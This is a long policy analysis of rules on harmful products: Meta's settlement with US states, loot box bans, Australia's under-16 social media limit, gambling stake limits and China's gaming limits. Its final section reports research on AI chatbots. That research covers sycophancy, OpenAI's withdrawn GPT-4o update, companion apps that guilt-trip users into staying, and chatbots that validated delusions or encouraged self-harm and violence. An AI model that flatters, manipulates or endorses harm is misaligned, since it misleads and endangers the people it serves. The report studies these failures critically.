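Meta will pay the full sum only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). This condition makes some sense as policy, because a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can open TikTok. It also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. Meta will lose fewer users to those rivals if they agree, and will pay less if they refuse.

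Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the first witness at the trial, called the settlement a "significant milestone" but said it lets Meta define harm. He argued that a two-hour limit does nothing about what the feed delivers during those two hours. Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, was disappointed that recommendation algorithms stay on by default. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed or turn off autoplay, but they have to find the setting (ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026)). The criticism of the defaults is strong because few people change default settings, and ranking is the feature whose effect on use the platforms have measured best. Béjar liked the section on age checks because outsiders will test whether they work.

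Spread over ten years, the $18 billion settlement comes to $1.8 billion a year, only about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The settlement also leaves the lawsuits by families and school districts in place. Lawyers told The Information that it was unlikely to help the company much in those cases (*Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*).

It may still be the most important American rule on social media for young people so far. This binding rule came 15 years and ten months after Instagram's launch. It also avoids the legal challenges that have held up state laws. NetChoice sued to stop Virginia from imposing a default limit of one hour a day, but Meta can't easily argue that a two-hour limit it agreed to violates its rights.

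### What faster rules give up

| Route and case | From | Until | Time | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation, Japan | Press report, May 2012 | In force, July 2012 | 8 weeks | One kind of loot box |
| Reinterpretation, Netherlands | Regulator's finding, April 2018 | Order, October 2019 | 18 months | One company; annulled in 2022 |
| Voluntary code, Britain | Call for evidence, September 2020 | Deadline, July 2024 | 3 years 10 months | All paid loot boxes, on paper |
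| New regulations, Britain | Decision, June 2026 | Start date, May 2027 | 11 months | About 11 platforms |
| New statute, Australia | Promise, September 2024 | In force, December 2025 | 15 months | Large platforms |
| State law, Ohio | Passed, July 2023 | Court victory, June 2026 | 2 years 11 months | Platforms in one state |
| Lawsuit, US states | Filed, October 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | 2 years 10 months | One company |
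| Federal statute, US | Bill, February 2022 | None | 4 years 10 months so far | Platforms nationwide |

The differences in speed are too large to be explained by the choice of starting dates, although those dates are not equivalent, since a lawsuit begins when someone files it and a promise may follow years of argument. Reinterpretation can be the fastest route by far, and a new law can be nearly as fast where the government controls the legislature and no court is likely to block it. Litigation takes around three years even when it goes well, but it can continue while a legislature is deadlocked. The British code took longer than the Australian statute and imposed no obligations.

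In these cases, fast rules seem to have been narrow more often than short-lived. Japan's rule was the fastest and has lasted 14 years, because it covered a single design that fitted the old wording well. The Dutch regulator tried to cover much more with wording that fitted less well, and had to start again. Belgium's rule was both fast and broad, but only because legislators in 1999 had happened to write an unusually broad law.

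Another drawback of fast legislation is that it leaves difficult decisions for regulators to make later. Australia's regulator had a year to work out what "reasonable steps" meant, and Ofcom will name the platforms in the same month that the British rules begin. This can be sensible, because a regulator can correct its guidance much more easily than a parliament can amend a law. But Australian legislators voted on the age limit before anyone had shown that platforms could check ages reliably, so they could not know how many children the law would keep off social media.

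## What the rules changed once they were in force

A rule ends the effective lag only if it reduces people's exposure to the harmful feature. Exposure fell sharply when Norway removed its slot machines in 2007 and when Britain cut the maximum stake on betting terminals in 2019. But after Belgium banned loot boxes, most of the top-earning iPhone games still had them. In Australia, four-fifths of children aged 10 to 15 were still using restricted platforms three months after the age limit took effect.

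### Loot boxes in Belgium

In 2022, four years after Belgium's regulator decided that the gambling law covered loot boxes, Leon Xiao examined the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games for *Breaking Ban* and found that 82 still made money from randomized purchases. Among games rated suitable for children of 12 and over, the share was 80.2%. A similar count in Britain a year earlier had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100, so the ban doesn't seem to have made them rarer on iPhones.

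Xiao had published his method before collecting the data, so he couldn't adjust it afterwards to get a more striking number. But he counted games on sale and didn't measure what Belgians spent. The three games that the regulator found illegal in 2018 were console and PC games, where the ban probably had more effect. Xiao thought it had likely protected players of some well-known companies' games.

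He nonetheless advised other countries against a blanket ban. He argued that an unenforced ban gives parents a false sense of security and rewards the companies that ignore it, because their games replace those that responsible companies withdraw. He expected some players to get round even an enforced ban. The technical measures that companies had taken to comply were easy to bypass, and the heaviest spenders are the most likely to bypass them.

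Some companies complied after Xiao published his results. *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) lists *Empires & Puzzles* in August 2022 and Roblox in September. The day after Roblox complied, the Belgian regulator accepted Xiao's findings and called a general ban "difficult to enforce". It suggested that allowing some loot boxes under set conditions might protect players better.

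These late withdrawals slightly weaken the case against bans. The companies changed their games within weeks of press reports about one researcher's count, apparently without being fined or prosecuted. A regulator that repeated the count every year and wrote to the companies might have achieved much more, at little cost. Xiao's evidence is strong against an unenforced ban, but it can't show how well an enforced one would have worked.

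### Two studies of Australia's age limit

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales recruited 436 adolescents before Australia's age limit began in December 2025 and surveyed 408 of them again about three months later. Their paper, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found that more than 85% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the previous week, mostly through their own accounts. Only two-thirds of these users had encountered any age check, and most commonly the platform just asked their age.

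To estimate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be almost identical except that the law applies to only one of them, so the law would probably be the cause of any sudden jump in social media use at the 16th birthday. They found no clear jump, but their estimate can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The estimated difference in daily use was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, because only 87 participants were close enough to the cut-off to count. The researchers had planned the study to detect a halving of daily use and could easily have missed a smaller effect.

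The simple before-and-after figures are a bit more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law reduced their daily use by about 17 points. That is a big assumption, because parents may relax their own rules at 16, and use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed.

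The second study, *Early days, early insights* (2026), followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 over roughly the same months. The regulator, eSafety, wrote it with advice from Stanford University.

| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
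| Child had used Pinterest, which the rule did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Child agreed that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent did not know that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About a fifth of the children with accounts no longer had one, but use fell by only a twentieth. The largest fall in accounts was on YouTube, which anyone can watch without logging in. Losing an account may still matter if the design causes the harm, because viewers who aren't logged in get fewer notifications and a less personal feed. The study had no comparison group, and because children tend to use social media more as they grow older, it may slightly understate the effect.

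Children rarely needed elaborate workarounds to keep their accounts. When asked why they still had one, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18% said it had misjudged their age, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. In the Newcastle study, 15–19% of under-16s had used a fake account, and only 2–3% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location.

The Molly Rose Foundation surveyed 1,050 Australian children aged 12 to 15 and found that 61% of those who had previously used restricted platforms still had an active account, according to ProPakistani's *Over 60% Australian Teens Are Still Using Social Media Despite The Ban* (2026). The foundation opposes blanket bans, but its figure is consistent with the others.

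### Where Australian children went instead

Within three months, children had made a fairly small shift to other apps and games. In the regulator's study, they used messaging apps and online video games more often than before. More of them used Pinterest and BeReal, which the rule did not cover, and Reddit and Kick, which it did. Girls used messaging apps more often but did not use social media any less.

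The children don't appear to have moved to AI companions. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the regulator found no statistically significant change in chatbot use. In the Newcastle study, 23–40% of each age group said they had spent less time with AI companions since the rule began, and 8–12% said they had spent more. Neither result shows what would happen if the rule worked, because children who still have TikTok don't need a substitute for it.

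### Removed accounts and enforcement

The companies' own figures seem much better. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Meta (2026) counted more than 750,000 by the end of June, including over 500,000 it had removed before the law took effect. Its total had reached 1,536,000 by December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

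The number of removed accounts is a poor measure of how many children have left. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15. If the regulator's survey is right, about 430,000 of them had an Instagram account before the rule and 250,000 had a Facebook account, or 680,000 accounts in all. Meta has removed more than twice that number. Some children must have had several accounts or opened new ones, and some may have denied having one when surveyed. Meta may also have removed some adults' accounts by mistake. Finding out how many children have left would require a count of the under-16s still using the apps, which is much harder to get.

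The doubling since June does suggest that Meta had been able to do more all along. It came while pressure from the government was growing:

- In March 2026 the regulator criticized the platforms for letting children retry the same age check until they passed, according to JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026), and opened investigations.
- In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, reported.
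- In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was using new powers to prepare a court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Nobody had yet filed one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, who also cites August data showing a fall of one percentage point in teenagers' use of TikTok.

A year after the rule began, the investigation was still open. Wells conceded that "there are still far too many kids on social media" but said that systemic change takes time (Smalley (2026), in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*). The government has also compared the rule to minimum drinking ages (iTnews (2026), in *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*). Few people think shops should be allowed to sell alcohol to teenagers just because teenagers still drink.

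Attitudes moved in the direction the government wanted, and faster than behaviour. The share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while use of restricted platforms fell by four. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. If many teenagers stay on social media mainly because their friends are there, believing that fewer of their peers use it could eventually lead them to use it less. But the change in children's beliefs may also mean that they have started hiding their use from each other, as some seem to be hiding it from their parents.

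The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a shop assistant sees each customer, whereas half the children who kept accounts said the platform had never asked their age. In a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba distinguished between legislating a restriction and enforcing it.

### British betting shops after the £2 limit

The £2 stake limit on fixed-odds betting terminals ended £100 spins in every shop the day it took effect, and nobody had to check who was playing. The Gambling Commission's industry statistics show that players' losses on betting-shop machines fell by roughly a third in the first year, to a little over £1 billion.

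The other two-thirds remained largely because players moved to the much faster £2 slot games on the same terminals. After the limit, roulette brought in hardly anything, and slots accounted for nearly all of what was left. The limit stopped very large losses in a single session, as Tracey Crouch had promised, but the machines stayed profitable and people could still lose money on them steadily. The statistics can't show how many problem gamblers benefited.

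Far fewer shops closed at first than the 4,500 the bookmakers had said were at risk. More than a year after the cut, Zarb-Cousin put the losses at around 1,000 shops and 4,000 jobs, compared with the 20,000 jobs in the forecast. He added that 700 of the closures were William Hill's, and that shops had been moving to a single member of staff anyway. He had campaigned for the limit, but he was using the regulator's figures. Later figures are somewhat closer to the bookmakers' forecast. Britain had about 8,300 betting shops in March 2019 and fewer than 6,000 six years later. That whole decline is still only about half the number the industry said was at risk, and part of it came from the pandemic and from customers who would have moved to their phones regardless.

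### Online slots

People in Britain lost a little over £2 billion on online slots in the year after the cut and about £3.6 billion in 2023–24. Former terminal players may have contributed to this growth, but online slots were already growing before 2019, and the government closed betting shops for months during the pandemic. Researchers can't separate these causes using national totals. They would have to follow the same gamblers from the shops to their phones, and they can't do that because the machine records are anonymous.

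Whatever its size, the route stayed open for six years after the terminals' £2 limit, because online slot games had no legal maximum stake until 9 April 2025. Wiggin's *Gambling White Paper* gives the new maximum as £5 a spin, with a £2 maximum for players aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. Zarb-Cousin had pointed out years earlier that the gap was odd, since British gambling law is supposed to set tighter limits on machines that are easier to reach, and a phone is easier to reach than a terminal.

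The online limit is much looser than it looks. Since 2021 online slots have had to take at least 2.5 seconds a spin, which allows 1,440 spins an hour:

- £5 online slots: 1,440 × £5 = £7,200 staked an hour
- £2 roulette on a terminal: 180 × £2 = £360 staked an hour

If a slot game keeps 5% of stakes, a customer betting the maximum as fast as the game allows loses £360 an hour on average. The same person playing £2 roulette, which keeps about 3%, loses around £11 an hour. In the first three months of the £5 limit, losses on online slots were more than a tenth higher than a year before. Losses might have risen faster without the limit, but most players had probably been betting less than £5 a spin already.

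### Norway's removal of slot machines

Norway went further than Britain and got clearer results. Slot machines spread through its shops, kiosks and petrol stations in the 1990s, and by the mid-2000s they took well over half of all money legally staked. Parliament voted in 2003 to hand the machines to the state gambling company, but private operators fought the plan in court for four years. In July 2006, during the court fight, the government stopped the machines from accepting banknotes. A year later it removed the machines altogether.

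Players could still use coins after the ban on banknotes, so the ban was a useful test of making slot machines slightly more tedious to feed. It reduced harm even among children too young to play legally. *Limited cash flow on slot machines* (Hansen and Rossow, 2010) compared school surveys of more than 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 from before and after the ban. Pupils played slot machines 20% less often after it, and the share reporting gambling problems also fell by about a fifth. Overall gambling fell by only about 10%, so some pupils may have switched to other games, though not enough to cancel the effect.

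Ingeborg Lund (2009) studied the full removal by surveying about 1,300 adults who had played the machines, before and after they disappeared. People gambled less often and fewer had gambling problems, with little sign that they had switched to other games or to illegal machines. National spending on gambling dropped, and calls to the gambling helpline fell steeply. Calls can fall for other reasons, such as less advertising for the helpline, but here they fell along with spending and the gambling reported in the surveys.

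These studies did not compare Norway with another country, and the timing helped Norway. In 2007 few people could gamble on their phones, so a player who lost the machine in the local kiosk had no close substitute. The state company also brought machines back from late 2008, in smaller numbers. Players had to use a personal card, which enforced daily and monthly loss limits and mandatory breaks. Australia's clubs had called a similar system "un-Australian". Problem gambling did not disappear. Surveys by the University of Bergen put the rate at 0.9% of adults in 2015, 1.4% in 2019, when foreign gambling sites were popular, and 0.6% in 2022.

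### China's limits on gaming time

From November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Players had to register with their real names so that companies could tell who was a minor.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, tested this rule with more than seven billion hours of playtime records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. They counted an account as heavily used if it was in use for more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. After the rule began, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be heavily used in a given week as before.

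The study's main weakness is that its records did not include players' ages, so a rise in heavy play by adults could have hidden a fall among children. But a very large fall would have been hard to hide unless minors made up only a small part of the heavy players. The study also covered only games built with Unity, many of them from small companies that may have enforced the rule less carefully than large ones such as Tencent.

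In September 2021, China tightened its gaming limit for minors to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China that month, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But Tencent could count only the players it knew to be minors, so a boy using his grandmother's account would have been counted as an adult. Tencent also used facial recognition to catch such cases, so some of the fall was probably real, though nobody outside the company could tell how much.

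### Limits on the product and checks on the user

Limits built into a product or its supply seem to have worked better than rules that depend on knowing the user's age.

| Rule | Depends on age? | Who had to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway removes slot machines, 2007 | No | Machine operators | Less gambling and fewer problems |
| Japan ends complete gacha, 2012 | No | Two leading platforms and their developers | Design disappeared, ordinary gacha stayed |
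| Britain's £2 terminal limit, 2019 | No | Licensed bookmakers | £100 spins ended, machine losses fell by about a third |
| Britain's online slot limits, 2025 | Partly | Licensed gambling sites | Losses still rising in the first months |
| Belgium's loot box ban, 2018 | No | Any publisher selling games in Belgium | 82 of the top 100 iPhone games still had them |
| Australia's age limit, 2025 | Yes | Ten large platforms | Accounts down by a fifth, use by a twentieth |
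| China's playtime limit, 2019 | Yes | All online game companies | No fall in heavy play in the games studied |

One reason is that an age limit requires many more correct decisions. When a terminal can't accept more than £2, an inspector can test one machine and learn about thousands. An age limit requires a separate judgment about every user, and many users want that judgment to be wrong. A platform also loses a customer each time it correctly turns someone away, so it has little incentive to check carefully, and parents sometimes help their children get past the check.

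Belgium is harder to explain, because its ban applied to players of every age and still failed on iPhones. The difficulty of enforcement explains this better than the ban's design does. British bookmakers need a licence, which the regulator can revoke, and a few suppliers control the software on nearly all the terminals. Belgium had to enforce its ban against publishers all over the world, most of which had no Belgian licence to lose. Japan's ban on complete gacha also covered software, but the two companies that ran the gaming platforms could make developers comply. Belgium might have got further by making Apple and Google responsible for compliance, since their stores distribute nearly all mobile games.

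Age checks can work in some cases. Barnes and colleagues contrast Australia's results with Britain's age checks for pornography sites, after which visits fell by 30–50%. Subscriptions to some VPN services rose by more than 1,000%, so part of that fall may be British users whose VPNs make them appear to be in another country. Since 2019, British gambling sites have had to verify a customer's age and identity before the first bet. They can do this fairly reliably because customers have to give payment details anyway. A social media account is free, so it doesn't require payment details, and a child can open another in a few minutes.

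The table can't prove the general claim. The clearest successes, in Norway and Britain, both concern physical gambling machines, which inspectors can find and count, so it is hard to separate the effect of the type of rule from the effect of the type of product. The online slot limits also show that a limit on the product achieves little if it is set above what most people were already spending. The £50 rule of 2015 had a different weakness, because customers could bet just under £50 or open an account.

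Legislators agree most easily on age limits, which are the hardest rules to enforce. Limits on the product itself are harder to pass because they also restrict adults who weren't harming themselves. Most of the new social media rules, including Meta's settlement with the American states, rely on age limits. Britain's planned ban on infinite feeds for people without an account is an exception, because a platform could obey it without knowing the viewer's age.

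## What is known about harm from AI companions and assistants

In randomized trials, chatbots have changed adults' loneliness only a little, and not always in the same direction. Some people have come to serious harm during long conversations with chatbots, but nobody knows how often the chatbot was the cause. Researchers know even less about how chatbots affect children, because the trials have recruited adults.

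### How many people use chatbots for company

Surveys of how many people turn to chatbots for company use different questions and produce very different results. The British figures below come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The American figures come from surveys cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) and *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

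| People surveyed | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers | Have ever used a companion | About 75% |
| US teenagers | Regularly use AI for companionship | 52% |
| US teenagers | Use generative AI for emotional support | 13% |
| US adults | Have used AI for social companionship | 16% |
| US adults | Have used chatbots for mental health | 24% |
| British adults | Used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
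| British adults | Did so every week | 8% |

Of the adults in the British total, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. But personal talk is a small part of what people use assistants for. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Many people seem to confide in an assistant, but only now and then.

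The highest figure for teenage use includes anyone who tried a companion once out of curiosity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

In October 2026, after eight states had sued it, OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenage users used ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The first figure is a share of teenagers, not of their use, so it includes those who do homework with ChatGPT and then confide in it for hours. Some teenagers could also be heavy users despite the low average. If 5% spent two hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.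 Even so, the figures suggest that most teenagers don't use ChatGPT mainly as a companion.

### Flattery learned from approval

People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so training a chatbot on those ratings makes it more likely to agree with users even when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in all the selected posts, but the models on average said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

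The researchers then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. The study measured what people intended just after the chat, and some may have apologised anyway once they had calmed down.

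The effects over several weeks were smaller. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. People who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. The first group spent no less time with other people.

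In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Competition between companies is therefore unlikely to remove sycophancy by itself, although nearly half the participants preferred one of the other two chatbots.

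### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures during training and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept flattery down.

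A modest weight on approval can be enough to change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. On the main measure alone, the honest answer wins. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins:

- honest: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71
- flattering: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.

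None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, and the A/B test didn't reveal the problem because users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and released it. Meta's engineers made a similar mistake with a social chatbot, but their A/B test exposed it because engagement fell.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

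Users were exposed to this version for less than a week, whereas £100 spins stayed in British betting shops for about 20 years. This is good evidence for societal self-correction, and it shows how easily a company can reverse a change to software it runs itself. But this version was so flattering that people noticed within days, and a slightly milder one might have passed every test and stayed. Withdrawing it also didn't end sycophancy in general, and Cheng and colleagues were still reporting it across the industry that October. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

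### Simulated affection and memory

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that was associated with humour, claims of feelings and personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make versions of the same model that ranged from cold to very warm. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

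At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. But people with warm versions were about six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI company in future. Of all participants, 23% grew more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of dependency, because people with addictions can also want something more as they like it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

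Signs of dependency are not the same as addiction, and the warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health, apart from a brief lift in mood after each conversation. The warmest version put people off. Moderate warmth, at 0.5 on the researchers' scale, had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28.

Kirk and colleagues let some of the chatbots use a participant's earlier conversations. People clearly noticed, but this memory hardly changed their attachment, though it did make them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend than a tool. The study's one month may be too short a test, because a chatbot has much more to remember after several years. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

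### Pleas to stay

Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They used GPT-4o to write the user's side of each conversation, sent a goodbye after four exchanges, and repeated this 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative:

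- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%

Some replies appealed to guilt, some hinted at a secret, and some had the character grab the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion apps don't have to produce them. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies wanted these replies or their models learned them from fiction and from training for engagement.

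Manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting longer in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, each participant said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. On average, people who got the polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages.

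De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times more engagement. That is accurate for messages, but the extra time was less than a minute and a half. If the tactic worked every night for a year, it would add about eight hours. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and many were being polite, but enjoyment didn't explain it. In another experiment, these farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that uses them may eventually lose customers.

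### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

The most serious reports concern people who became deluded or suicidal while a chatbot agreed with them. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that the conversations had harmed them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about a fifth the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time.

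These figures can't be generalized to ordinary users, because the study included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusional thinking. But the failures did happen in real conversations. Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after messages about romance or the chatbot's sentience, though these topics may be a result of heavy use as well as a cause.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a rational user can spiral into delusion. A much simpler calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a man thinks the odds are 1 to 100 that he has made a great discovery in physics, and treats each agreeing reply as twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. Seven such replies raise the odds to 128 to 100, so he now thinks he is probably right. But if the chatbot would have agreed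 in any case, its replies were not evidence that he was right. The model shows how a spiral could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

Psychiatrists have only scattered evidence so far. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Only seven focused on psychosis, and those were mostly theoretical. One theory, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), is that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

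Case reports usually involve several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot confirmed the delusions, but drugs had set off the illness. The doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors, and not the main one.

OpenAI has published the only large estimates of how common these conversations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users who show each sign in a given week:

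- possible psychosis or mania: 0.07%
- explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent: 0.15%
- heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15%

Diel and colleagues put 0.15% of users at more than a million people, so 0.07% would be around half a million. These are counts of ChatGPT users in trouble, many of whom would have been in trouble without it. The counts are uncertain because the signs are rare. If only 0.05% of users were really planning suicide, and OpenAI's detector caught them all but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, OpenAI would still report 0.15%, and two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. OpenAI warns about false positives but has not published enough for outsiders to work out how many there are.

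OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory replies to suicidal users 65% less often. In a deliberately difficult test, 91% of its replies met the company's standard, up from 77%. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, the kind that Moore and colleagues studied. The improvement, if real, is in the chatbot's replies, and nobody has shown that fewer users came to harm.

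### Trials of loneliness and well-being

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early trial, which came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

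Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than lighter users, even after adjusting for how they had started. This widely discussed result is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and a lonely week may have led them to talk more. Conversation topics, however, were assigned at random. People who had to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also less dependent, which is some evidence against the theory that intimate conversation makes people dependent.

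In mid-2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, an effect about as large as the gain in well-being from giving up Facebook for four weeks. They also saw more people in person and did not work longer hours. Their mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

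More than four-fifths of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. A general assistant may therefore make people slightly lonelier, even without flattery or affection, because it is easier to ask than a person. If so, removing manipulative features would not remove the effect.

The result is fairly fragile. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have made an effort to see friends. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who were paid much more for complying. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this difference. Everyone in the study had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

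For dedicated companions, the longest study is observational. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who still used it intensively saw others less in person, and people who saw others less had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size of this route:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with other people. The chatbot may not cause even that difference, because unhappy people may both avoid company and talk to Character.AI. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, so for many people the attachment doesn't last.

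### Evidence of benefit

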